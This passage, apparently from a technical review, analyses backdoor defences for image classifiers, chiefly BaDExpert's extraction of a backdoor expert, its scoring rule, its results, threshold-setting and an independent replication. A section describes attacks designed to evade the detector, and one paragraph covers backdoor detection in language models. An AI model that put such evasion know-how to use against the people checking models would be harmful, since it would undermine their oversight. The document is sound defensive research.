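|---|---|---|---|---|
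| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 44.8% | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| German traffic signs | 96.8% | 41.0% | 99.3% | 83.0% |

The asymmetry is clear in both cases, though on traffic signs the backdoor lost 16 points.

BaDExpert scores each input by the expert's confidence in the original model's answer, and combines that score with one from an auxiliary model. It does not reject every input that the expert and the original model put in the same class, because an expert with 45% clean accuracy has kept a good deal of normal skill. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the expert and the original model must both be correct on at least 39% of clean pictures, so rejecting on agreement alone would reject at least that many.

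### What the learning rate does

At a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the default, clean accuracy and attack success can both fall to about zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that SEAM works in this range, and that the two groups' results may differ because they used different learning rates.

The details of the ten-run test support this. With 1,000 pictures in batches of 256, one epoch takes only four steps. For four steps to destroy a 92% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate, they must be large. But Zhu and colleagues do not give the learning rate for this test, and Xie and colleagues did not repeat it at a lower rate, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

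Fine-tuning in large steps can make a network forget even when the labels are right. Xie and colleagues make their auxiliary model this way, in a process much like SEAM without the wrong labels. They fine-tune another copy of the suspect network on correctly labelled pictures, using a different optimiser and an initial learning rate of 0.1. Clean accuracy drops to about zero in the first epoch or two, then recovers to about 80% with 2,000 reserved pictures, or 60% with 1,000. The backdoor is weaker afterwards.

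Other differences between the experiments probably matter too. In nine of the ten runs by Zhu and colleagues, some pictures kept their correct labels. These help maintain clean accuracy but do nothing to preserve the backdoor, which could explain why attack success fell slightly faster. SEAM continues until accuracy on its forgetting set is below 20%, whereas the extraction algorithm stops after one epoch, when clean accuracy is typically still above 40%.

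The right learning rate varies enormously between networks. These are the values that Xie and colleagues chose for extraction:

| Dataset | Network | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 | 0.00008 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110, with a ready-made backdoor subnetwork | 0.01 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet18 | 0.000025 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 and ResNet101 | 0.0001 |
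| ImageNet | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.000001 |

The largest rate is 10,000 times the smallest. The backdoor subnetwork may tolerate such a high rate because it shares few weights with the rest of the model, though Xie and colleagues do not test this.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe BaDExpert as insensitive to the learning rate. Against a blended-image attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC stayed between 97.6% and 99.2% for rates from 0.00005 to 0.0005, then fell to 95.2% at 0.001 and 92.5% at 0.005. That tenfold range of good values is reassuring for that network. But the high AUROCs at the upper end are little evidence that the expert works, because the auxiliary model alone reached 96.4% against the same attack. At a rate of 0.001, the expert apparently contributed nothing.

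### Why the backdoor might outlast the normal skill

Training a neural network on a new task can quickly destroy an old skill by changing weights that the skill depends on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning on clean pictures with wrong labels directly trains the network against its normal task, but it harms the backdoor only to the extent that the backdoor depends on the same weights.

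For example, suppose a toy model with two weights classifies a picture as a dog if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and as a cat otherwise. The content x₁ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the model classifies all clean pictures correctly, but a cat with the trigger scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the model classifies it as a dog.

Suppose we now train the model on clean pictures with the labels swapped. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 for every clean picture, so w₂ stays at 3 while w₁ falls. When w₁ reaches −0.5, the model gets every clean picture wrong, but a cat with the trigger scores 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and is still classified as "dog".

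Qi and colleagues analyse a richer version of this situation to explain confusion training. They use an overparameterised linear model, meaning one with more weights than it needs to fit its training data, and two classes whose examples follow Gaussian distributions. They show that such a model can forget clean examples faster than poisoned ones, and Xie and colleagues use this result as an intuitive justification for extraction.

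The result does not prove that a deep network will behave the same way. A linear model has fixed input features, and training changes only the weight on each. In a deep network, training on wrong labels also changes the features, including any that the trigger relies on. Early filters may respond to both the trigger and normal content, and later layers combine their outputs, so few weights are as isolated as w₂. The theorem also assumes a sufficiently small learning rate and a suitable number of steps, but does not specify either for a real network. Qi and colleagues warn that the analysis provides no security guarantee for deep learning models in general.

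Zhu and colleagues come closer to deep networks with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network as linear in small changes to its weights. Suppose the defender trains on a set of pictures F. The approximation gives the resulting change in the network's outputs on any inputs X as

Δ(X) = ‖φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ [φ(F) φ(F)ᵀ + μI]⁻¹ r‖²

Here φ describes each input by how the network's output responds to small changes in each weight, μ is a constant that stabilises the calculation, I is the identity matrix, and r is the gap between the labels in F and the network's current answers. The labels enter the formula only through r. For an accurate network, r is close to zero with correct labels and as large as possible with wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that random wrong labels are the best way to make a network forget an unknown backdoor. (Strictly, their proof shows that wrong labels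 maximise an upper and a lower bound on Δ.)

Even maximum forgetting need not be equal for all inputs, however. The term φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ measures how similar the inputs X are to the mislabelled pictures. If the trigger makes an input's features very different from those of clean pictures, Δ should be smaller for that input. Zhu and colleagues use this dissimilarity to argue that the recovery phase will not revive the backdoor. The same argument suggests that the backdoor should outlast the normal skill in the forgetting phase. This agrees with what Xie and colleagues observed but disagrees with the ten-run test.

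The formula also contains no learning rate, because it describes where training ends up and assumes that the weights do not move far. It therefore cannot explain why larger steps destroy both skills. It also does not explain why fine-tuning at a rate of 0.1 wipes out clean accuracy when the labels are correct and r is small.

Natural backdoors mostly survived fine-tuning on wrong labels in the tests by Xie and colleagues, though they should be easy to erase if only their overlap with the normal skill mattered. One possible reason is that triggers tend to produce very strong responses. A small change in the weights may flip the label of an ordinary picture, whose correct class leads by a modest margin, but not that of a triggered picture, whose target class leads by a wide one. The backdoor is also stronger in the toy model, where w₂ starts three times as large as w₁. The forgetting curves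 cannot show whether a backdoor is separate from the normal skill or merely stronger.

SEAM's weaker results fit the idea that overlap matters somewhat. Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on CIFAR-10 against Adaptive-Blend, an attack that makes the network's internal features similar for triggered and clean pictures. About 22% of attacks still succeeded after recovery. For natural backdoors, the figure was 43% to 60%. Relearning the normal task probably restored features that these backdoors also used. But these tests used a recovery set a tenth of the usual size, which may explain part of the difference.

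### Other wrong labels and fewer pictures

Besides shifting each label to the next class, Xie and colleagues tried giving each picture a random wrong class, as in SEAM. They also tried replacing the usual training target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with 0 for the correct class and the same positive number for all the others. This trains the network to avoid the correct class without favouring any other.

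All three schemes removed much of the normal skill but left the backdoor in place, and the resulting detectors worked about equally well. Xie and colleagues chose the shift because they found it easier to pick stable settings for it. The comparison suggests that random labels are not why SEAM erases backdoors, though they give no figures for it.

Extraction can also work with very few pictures. Xie and colleagues tried between 1 and 2,000, and could always produce some gap between clean accuracy and attack success by choosing a small enough learning rate. This makes sense, because damaging a skill takes much less information than teaching one.

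The learning rate is hard to choose. Xie and colleagues suggest a rate at which clean accuracy falls to about 40%, but a defender with one labelled picture can only measure an accuracy of 0% or 100%. The defender could instead measure accuracy on unlabelled pictures by treating the original model's predictions as correct. This should work as long as the original model is accurate and nearly all the pictures are clean. Qi and colleagues similarly use the backdoored network to label the reserved clean set in confusion training.

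### Checking that the backdoor survived

Xie and colleagues could plot attack success during extraction because they had the triggers. A defender who doesn't have them can only measure clean accuracy. If it falls almost to zero, the steps were probably too large and the backdoor may have been lost too. If it falls to 45%, the tests on known attacks suggest that the backdoor is still there. The defender can't confirm this from accuracy alone, because a network with no planted backdoor would lose accuracy in the same way.

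The defender can detect only one of the two ways extraction can fail. If the expert keeps too much normal skill, it will agree with the original model on clean pictures, and the defender will see these false alarms when testing it on reserved examples. If the expert loses the backdoor, it may still look excellent on those examples because it disagrees with the original model on nearly all of them. But it will also disagree on triggered inputs, so they will look clean.

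As a partial check, the defender could reconstruct a trigger from the original model, as Neural Cleanse does, and test whether it still works on the expert. Zhu and colleagues used a similar procedure to measure how well SEAM suppresses natural backdoors. They reconstructed a trigger for each network and applied it before and after the repair. On VGG-16, its success rate fell from 76.6% to 43.2%. However, the check can't be used when the search fails to find a trigger, which is when extraction is most useful.

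The defender could also plant their own backdoor in a spare copy of the model and extract it at several learning rates. Since they would know the trigger, they could measure the learning rate at which attack success begins to fall for that network. Xie and colleagues do not report trying this. It would at least let the defender use a learning rate measured on the right network design instead of one borrowed from another network. However, the attacker's backdoor could be weaker than the planted one and disappear at a rate that the planted one survives.

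## BaDExpert: the detection rule, its accuracy and its false alarms

The simplest way to use a backdoor expert as a detector is to run each input through both the expert and the original model, and reject it if they choose the same class. If the backdoor's target class is "dog", both models label a cat picture containing the trigger as "dog", so the detector rejects it. The original model labels a clean cat picture as "cat", but the expert can no longer classify clean inputs reliably and may label this one as "fish", so the detector accepts it.

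With a perfect expert, this rule would stop every successful triggered input and accept every clean input that the original model classifies correctly. Real experts remain too accurate on clean inputs to achieve this. Even an expert with a clean accuracy of only 40% would make the rule reject about a third of clean inputs. Longer fine-tuning would reduce these false alarms but could also erase the backdoor.

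### From agreement to a score

Xie and colleagues therefore use the expert's confidence instead of its top prediction. Let ŷ be the class the original model predicts for input x, and let b be the probability the expert assigns to ŷ. The detector rejects x if b is at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, for example, an expert that still classifies a clean dog image correctly with 45% confidence no longer causes a false alarm. This rule alone has an AUROC of 96.8% for a blended-image trigger on CIFAR-10.

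The auxiliary model has a weaker backdoor but keeps much of its normal skill, so the probability a that it gives to the original model's answer ŷ tends to be high on clean inputs and low on triggered ones. Rejecting inputs with low a has an AUROC of 96.4% against the same attack. The two copies make different mistakes, so BaDExpert combines their outputs in the ratio a/b, which is typically high for clean inputs and low for triggered ones.

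The experiments use a modified version of this ratio:

score = min{ a / (γb), (1 − b) / max(γ − a, 10⁻⁸) }

Here γ is 0.5, and the detector rejects the input if the score is at or below a threshold. The term a/(γb) is the original ratio, rescaled, and is small when the auxiliary model assigns ŷ a probability near 0. The other term is small when the expert assigns ŷ a probability near 1 and a is below 0.5. Because the score is the minimum of the two terms, a small value of either can cause a rejection. This helps detect triggered inputs on which one of the copies behaves imperfectly.

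The following example uses invented confidences and a threshold of 0.1. The original model answers "dog" each time.

| Input | Expert, b | Auxiliary, a | Ratio, a/b | a / (γb) | (1 − b) / max(γ − a, 10⁻⁸) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 80 million | 9.0 | Accept |
| Cat with trigger | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.041 | Reject |
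| Ambiguous picture | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.050 | 0.050 | Reject |

The ambiguous picture could be a cat with a trigger that still partly works on the auxiliary model, or a clean dog that the expert still recognises and the auxiliary model does not. The simple ratio would accept the picture at this threshold, but the modified score rejects it. That rejection is a false alarm if the picture is a clean dog.

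If the auxiliary model's confidence in "dog" were 0.6, the score would rise to 1.2 and the detector would accept the picture. With a threshold this low, the detector accepts nearly every input to which the auxiliary model assigns a confidence of at least 0.5, even when the expert's confidence in the target class is 99%. It therefore depends on fine-tuning both to weaken the backdoor in the auxiliary model and to preserve it in the expert. It also runs three networks on each input, which roughly triples the computation.

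### The likelihood-ratio argument

Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which applies to deciding which of two known distributions produced an observation. For any given false-positive rate, the test with the highest detection rate is a threshold on the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two distributions. They treat a as the probability of label ŷ under the clean distribution and b as its probability under the triggered one.

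This requires both models to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expert has just trained on only wrong labels, and the defender has no triggered inputs to check its calibration on.

Calibration would not be enough, because the detector sees the picture as well as the label. The likelihood ratio for the pair is

P_clean(x, ŷ) / P_trig(x, ŷ) = [P_clean(x) / P_trig(x)] × [P_clean(ŷ | x) / P_trig(ŷ | x)]

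BaDExpert's ratio estimates only the right-hand bracket. The left-hand bracket compares how common the picture is among clean inputs with how common it is among triggered ones. A stop sign with a yellow square is far more common among triggered inputs, and this difference alone may be enough to identify it as triggered.

Suppose every triggered input has the label t. Then P_trig(t | x) is 1 for any picture x, so an expert that matched these probabilities would predict t with complete confidence even for a clean picture. The defender would learn only the target class from it. The real expert is useful because, unlike this ideal one, it is more confident in t when the trigger is present. Its output b therefore carries some of the information about the picture that the formula leaves out, so the lemma doesn't explain why BaDExpert works.

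Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot ensure good calibration, and they designed the modified score to fit the confidences they observed. They illustrate the design with a plot of clean and triggered inputs from a warping attack. A defender could not make this plot, but the same formula and γ worked in all the paper's main experiments, so they do not seem to have fitted the score too closely to one attack.

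Xian and colleagues derive a likelihood ratio for the input itself in a much simpler setting. They assume that clean inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, that the classifier is linear, and that the trigger adds a fixed vector v. The best score then increases with

xᵀΣ⁻¹x − (x − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − v) = 2vᵀΣ⁻¹x − vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Only the term 2vᵀΣ⁻¹x depends on the input. It measures how far x points in the direction of the trigger, after allowing for the normal variation in the data. In this setting, a defender who knows the length of v can work out v from the backdoored classifier.

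That isn't possible for a deep network, so the practical detector does not use the trigger. It takes the activations φ(x) near the end of the network and computes (φ(x) − μ)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(φ(x) − μ), where μ is the average activation on clean examples and Σ̂ is a stabilised estimate of their covariance. The detector treats an input far from the clean average as suspicious. It needs no fine-tuning or extra network.

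Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 93% and 100% for seven attacks that both groups tested, compared with 96.1% to 100% for BaDExpert. The largest difference was for warping, where it scored 93% and BaDExpert scored 99.7%. But the two groups' attacks were not identical. For example, STRIP's AUROC on one of the seven was 55% in Xian and colleagues' tests and 99.3% in Xie and colleagues' tests.

### Results on CIFAR-10

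The main test of BaDExpert covered twelve attacks, using 2,000 reserved images and ResNet18 networks (and a ResNet110 for the subnetwork attack). These results are from the version published at ICLR 2024 and are averaged over three runs, with ± showing the standard deviation between runs.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with BaDExpert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 100.0% | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 100.0% |
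| 8 × 8 patch | 99.9% | 8.4% ± 3.3 | 99.2% |
| Blended image | 91.9% | 11.4% ± 6.5 | 99.2% |
| Corner patches, clean-label | 99.9% | 10.6% ± 7.1 | 99.0% |
| Faint stripes, clean-label | 82.7% | 1.6% ± 1.7 | 99.8% |
| Input-specific, from a generator (Dynamic) | 99.1% | 16.3% ± 5.4 | 99.1% |
| Input-specific, invisible noise | 99.9% | 1.1% ± 0.5 | 96.1% |
| Warping | 93.7% | 2.0% ± 0.3 | 99.7% |
| Reduced colour depth | 99.8% | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 100.0% |
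| Blended image, added by fine-tuning | 99.5% | 4.1% ± 1.8 | 99.6% |
| Neuron-exciting patch, added by fine-tuning | 100.0% | 7.0% ± 6.6 | 99.3% |
| Ready-made backdoor subnetwork | 99.9% | 0.4% ± 0.4 | 100.0% |

Xie and colleagues report that BaDExpert cut average attack success from 97.2% to 5.1%, with an average AUROC of 99.0%. The rows of their table average 5.3% and 99.25%, a difference too small to matter. Clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.3%. BaDExpert kept attack success below 20%, the paper's standard for a successful defence, in all twelve cases. Every other defence in the comparison failed against at least one attack.

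AUROC poorly predicts how many attacks succeed at the threshold in use. Against the Dynamic attack, AUROC was 99.1%, but 16.3% of attacks still succeeded. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made ten would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The invisible-noise attack has the lowest AUROC in the table but a success rate of only 1.1%. For the blended-image attack, the standard deviation between runs was 6.5 points in attack success but only 0.1 in AUROC.

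AUROC is the average catch rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so the catch rate at a false-positive rate of 1% has little effect on it. A detector can miss 16% of triggered inputs at that rate and still have an AUROC of 99% if it catches nearly all of them at 5% or 10%.

Xie and colleagues also used different data for the two columns, measuring attack success on the standard validation pictures and AUROC on copies with added noise. This probably explains why the invisible-noise figures are inconsistent. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 98.9% of the triggered inputs that fooled the original model. Raising the false-positive rate can only increase that share, so the AUROC on the same pictures must be at least 0.99 × 0.989, or 97.9%, but the reported figure is 96.1%. The added noise may have damaged the trigger, which is itself faint noise.

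### How fair the comparison is

STRIP lowered clean accuracy by 9.3 points and BaDExpert by 0.9, but this gap reflects their thresholds and doesn't show which detector is better. Xie and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 10% for STRIP and 1% for BaDExpert. In a network with 93% accuracy, rejecting 10% of clean pictures at random would lower accuracy by 9.3 points, and rejecting 1% would lower it by 0.9.

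Fewer attacks succeeded against BaDExpert than against STRIP or SCALE-UP. STRIP let 48.7% of attacks succeed on average despite raising ten times as many false alarms, and it would have let more through under a stricter limit on false alarms. SCALE-UP let 16.9% succeed at a threshold that lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points.

AUROC avoids the problem of unequal thresholds, and on this measure BaDExpert averaged 99%, against 83.5% for SCALE-UP, 81.1% for activation clustering, 73.1% for a detector that looks for unusual image frequencies, and 70.2% for STRIP. Activation clustering did slightly better than BaDExpert against three of the patch attacks, but it was close to chance against blended images and warping. It also needs many inputs to form clusters, so it cannot classify a single input on arrival.

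### Other datasets and networks

On German traffic signs, BaDExpert reduced the average success of seven attacks from 98.2% to 2.0%, with an AUROC of at least 99.9% for each. SCALE-UP averaged 62.7% on the same attacks. On ImageNet, with about 6,000 reserved pictures (roughly six per class), the results were also strong:

| Network | Attack | Attack success, no defence | With BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
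| ResNet18 | Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18 | Blended image | 92.2% | 4.9% |
| ResNet101 | Backdoor subnetwork | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Blended image | 93.2% | 0.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on both datasets. Xie and colleagues specify the 1% false-positive rate only for the CIFAR-10 results, so the rate here may have been lower. Alternatively, the detector may have mostly rejected pictures that the original model already misclassified, which does not lower accuracy.

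The CIFAR-10 tests on other network designs are less informative because Xie and colleagues give no attack success rates for them. BaDExpert's average AUROC over eight attacks was 98.3% on VGG-16 and 98.5% on MobileNetV2.

### What each model contributes

When the defender has 2,000 reserved CIFAR-10 pictures, the expert and the auxiliary model alone detect a blended-image trigger about equally well, and together they reach an AUROC of 99.2%. With fewer than 1,000 pictures, the auxiliary model cannot recover enough of its normal skill, so its AUROC falls below 90%, while the expert's stays at around 95%.

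The combination is more fragile than the expert when data is scarce:

| Reserved pictures | AUROC, patch | AUROC, blended image |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 72.9% |

With 200 pictures, a defender facing a blended-image trigger might do better using the expert alone. With 100, SCALE-UP outperformed BaDExpert against the same trigger, reaching 79.8%. The patch results alone would not have shown this weakness.

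Xie and colleagues also replaced the auxiliary model with networks repaired by four other methods. This is a harder test of the expert, because some of the repairs had failed. With a network repaired by pruning inactive neurons, the average AUROC was 58.6% without the expert and 96.3% with it. For a patch attack, AUROC rose from 10.1% to 100.0%, so the expert can apparently make up for an auxiliary model that still has its backdoor. But against Dynamic, AUROC rose only from 8.3% to 66.6%.

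Adding the expert can also make detection worse. For the invisible-noise attack, it lowered the AUROC for three of the four repaired networks, for example from 98.8% to 95.3% for the network repaired with Neural Cleanse.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Xie and colleagues report that BaDExpert caught 97.54% of triggered inputs in a warping attack on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Suppose 100 of a million pictures carry the trigger. At a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, a person who checked every rejected picture would examine about 10,000 to find 98 triggered ones. The attack also wouldn't stand out in the total number of alarms. If clean inputs set off alarms independently, the number of false alarms would vary between million-picture batches with a standard deviation of about 100, which is about as many alarms as the attack adds.

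For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, with the catch rate unchanged. Xie and colleagues do not report a catch rate at that false-positive rate. A defender would need about 30,000 clean test pictures, even with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

More recent work reports catch rates at fixed low false-positive rates. *IDEA* (2026), which tests detectors for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares them at target false-positive rates of 1% and 0.5%. In one of its tests, an older detector had an AUROC of 89.5% but caught only 2.6% of triggered steps at the 1% target, which shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most triggered steps at a low false-positive rate. *IDEA* also has a specific reason to avoid AUROC for its own detector, which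 gives most clean steps the same score.

The overall false-positive rate also doesn't show which clean inputs the detector rejects. The expert still has a strong association with the target class, so it may be unusually confident about clean pictures that belong to that class. IBD-PSC has this problem under warping, and Xie and colleagues do not give false-positive rates by class for BaDExpert. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, an overall rate of 1% could mean that the detector rejects 10% of the target class and nothing else. On ImageNet, rejecting every clean picture in the target class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, the loss that Xie and colleagues report. The loss was the same for networks with no planted backdoor, so the false alarms were probably more spread out, but overall accuracy is not enough to confirm this.

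### Setting the threshold

For the CIFAR-10 results, Xie and colleagues chose a threshold for each network that made the false-positive rate exactly 1%. They suggest that a defender set the threshold at the 1st percentile of scores on the reserved clean set. This is the 20th-lowest score in a set of 2,000 pictures but the second-lowest in a set of 200, where one unusual picture can change the threshold a lot.

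For fresh clean pictures drawn at random, the true false-positive rate at the kth-lowest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. It averages about 1% in both cases, but the spread is very different:

| Clean pictures used for the threshold | Middle 95% of true false-positive rates | False alarms per million clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.6% to 1.5% | 6,000 to 15,000 |
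| 200 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 1,000 to 28,000 |

However, the defender has already used the reserved pictures to fine-tune both copies. The expert was trained to avoid their correct labels, which lowers b, and the auxiliary model was trained on those labels for ten passes, which raises a. Both changes raise the scores of reserved pictures above those of new clean pictures, so the 1st percentile is too high and the detector will reject more than 1% of new clean inputs. The bias could be considerable, because the auxiliary model classifies only about 80% of new pictures correctly and probably does much better on those it trained on.

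The defender can avoid this by splitting the set, using 1,000 pictures for fine-tuning and 1,000 for setting the threshold. With 1,000 fine-tuning pictures, BaDExpert's AUROC for a blended image on CIFAR-10 is still about 98%. A threshold set on the other 1,000 would have a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases.

Xie and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold using incoming inputs that someone has checked by hand. These would be fresh and match current conditions, but a person could miss an invisible trigger. Triggered inputs usually have very low scores, so including even a few would lower the threshold and let more attacks through. Two triggered inputs among 200 checked ones would be enough to determine the threshold.

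A threshold set on one network might be useful for another. Xie and colleagues report that a fixed threshold of −0.003 on CIFAR-10 would have kept all attack success rates below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 5 points. Their formula cannot give a negative score, so the minus sign presumably comes from a reversed scale in their code. A 5-point loss still means far more false alarms than their 1% target.

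Xian and colleagues' rule guarantees an upper limit on the false-positive rate instead of estimating the rate this way. At 95% confidence, it cannot guarantee a limit below 3.0% with 2,000 examples or 9.6% with 200.

These limits are so high because the rule allows for sampling errors at every possible threshold. A defender who needs only one threshold can get a much better guarantee from the beta distribution. The chance that all n clean scores lie above the true 1st percentile is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. A defender with 299 fresh clean examples can therefore set the threshold at the lowest score and be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. With 2,000 examples, the 13th-lowest score gives the same guarantee and should catch more triggered inputs.

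Both guarantees require the calibration examples and future clean inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. New cameras or a change in the weather could break this assumption for road signs. The theorem of Xian and colleagues also requires continuous scores, so it doesn't cover SCALE-UP, whose scores take only six values. If BaDExpert's fine-tuning pictures are reused for calibration, the calibration scores and future scores no longer share a distribution. Strictly, the detector of Xian and colleagues has the same problem, because it uses the same clean examples to estimate μ and Σ̂ and to set the threshold. Its false-positive rate still stayed within the guaranteed limit in their tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

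### An independent test

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Many that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, either because attacks still succeeded or because clean accuracy collapsed.

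Detection results for language models also depend on the experimental set-up. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that methods for identifying backdoored models did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor either more or less aggressively than in the benchmarks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEAT, which screens inputs for triggers that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, failed when the trigger changed a classification instead.

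BaDExpert was among the defences that Abad and colleagues ran, and it did badly. These are its averages over attacks and network designs:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 81.0% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| 1% | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| 5% | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
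| 20% | 98.7% | 80.1% | 68.8% | 76.7% |

Without any defence, attack success averaged about 74% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, counting only the three attacks that worked on ImageNet. BaDExpert therefore seems to have stopped few attacks on CIFAR-100 and only some on ImageNet, mainly warping attacks. Xie and colleagues had reported success rates below 5% on ImageNet.

One possible reason is that Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defence's published code. The right learning rate for extraction varies greatly between networks, and too high a rate can erase the backdoor from the expert. The detector would then accept nearly every input, so clean accuracy and attack success would both stay high. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

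The two groups may also have counted rejected inputs differently. Xie and colleagues count a rejected triggered input as a failed attack. Abad and colleagues do not say how they count one, but they attribute the high attack success under SCALE-UP to backdoors remaining active on the inputs it does not filter out. If they measured attack success only on accepted inputs, the rate could be near 100% even if the detector caught 97% of triggered inputs.

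With no attack, BaDExpert's clean accuracy on ImageNet averaged 78.7%, compared with 69.4% for the four undefended network designs. Rejecting inputs cannot raise accuracy if each rejected clean input counts as an error, so either BaDExpert's average leaves out some of the weaker networks, which is possible because it excludes failed runs, or it covers only accepted inputs.

The results at higher poisoning rates suggest the same thing. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues varied the poisoned share for a blended-image attack from 0.1% to 10%. With BaDExpert in place, attack success was between 3.4% and 13.3% at poisoning rates up to 1%, 0.3% at 5%, and zero at 10%. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Abad and colleagues, attack success rose with the poisoned share, as expected if the detector rejected nothing or its rejections were not counted.

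Abad and colleagues did not use CIFAR-10, so their test does not contradict the results on that dataset. But it is discouraging for anyone hoping to use BaDExpert without tuning it, because a defender with no triggered inputs cannot check whether the default learning rate preserves the backdoor. Measuring attack success on the expert itself in these tests would show whether the extraction failed or the two groups counted rejections differently.

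## BaDExpert under attacks designed to evade it

An attacker who expects a defender to use BaDExpert can plant a backdoor that is hard to extract, or wait until the model is in use and submit inputs that the backdoor expert does not recognise. Xie and colleagues tested seven such attacks, including six existing ones and one they designed specifically against BaDExpert.

### Backdoors that depend on normal skill

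Extraction only works if a network can lose its normal skill and keep its backdoor. An attacker can try to prevent this by planting a backdoor that needs the normal skill, so that fine-tuning on wrong labels damages both. Four of the attacks take this approach:

- TaCT restricts the backdoor to pictures from certain classes. The network has to recognise what a picture shows, as well as the trigger, before it gives the target class.
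- Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch use a blended image and small patches respectively. Some triggered training pictures keep their correct labels, so the network cannot learn to rely on the trigger alone.
- The all-to-all attack has no single target class. The trigger moves each class to the one before it, so the network has to recognise a picture from class 3 in order to label it 2.

Natural backdoors are even more closely tied to the network's normal behaviour, because the network learned both from the same clean data. An attacker can look for one in a clean model without tampering with it.

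| Attack | Attack success, no defence | AUROC of BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 85.4% | 99.6% |
| Adap-Patch | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| All-to-all | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| Natural backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| Natural backdoor, German traffic signs | 99.3% | 92.8% |

Detection was worst for the all-to-all attack and the natural backdoors, where the dependence on normal skill is clearest. But Adap-Blend was no harder to detect than an ordinary blended image, for which the AUROC was 99.2%. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch were designed to defeat methods that search a network's internal features for two separate clusters, and they do so by making triggered and clean pictures look alike in those features. BaDExpert compares the outputs of three models, so similar features do not necessarily hide a trigger from it.

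The backdoor's dependence on normal features may also do less damage than expected because extraction stops early, before the expert has completely lost its ability to classify normal inputs. Perhaps training on wrong labels mainly changes how the last layers turn features into labels, and the backdoor can still use the features that identify a cat. Xie and colleagues do not test this.

The auxiliary model could also account for some of the good results. In an all-to-all attack, fine-tuning on correct labels trains the auxiliary model to label a cat as a cat, so it may assign low confidence to the original model's wrong answer even if the expert has lost the backdoor. Xie and colleagues report only the combined AUROC for these attacks, so a high figure does not prove that the backdoor survived extraction.

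In the all-to-all test, the attack moves labels down by one class, while extraction moves them up by one. If both had moved labels in the same direction, fine-tuning would have taught the expert the backdoor's own answers, and the test would have overstated how well detection works.

Xie and colleagues found that natural backdoors survived extraction into the expert better on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs. But the AUROCs were almost the same on both, so the weak point may be the auxiliary model. Fine-tuning it on clean pictures may not remove a backdoor that came from clean pictures.

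The table omits attack success with BaDExpert in place because Xie and colleagues do not report it for these attacks. AUROC gives only a limit on how many triggered inputs a detector catches. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 92.3% can catch at most 93.2% of them, and it could catch far fewer.

### Weaker and smaller triggers

An attacker can also plant a trigger at full strength and later use a fainter version, hoping to evade the detector while still fooling the original model. Xie and colleagues tried this with a blended image on CIFAR-10. The fourth column below, calculated from their success rates, gives the share of successful triggered inputs that BaDExpert rejected.

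| Trigger strength, compared with the planted one | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with BaDExpert | Successful inputs caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 40% | 94.4% |
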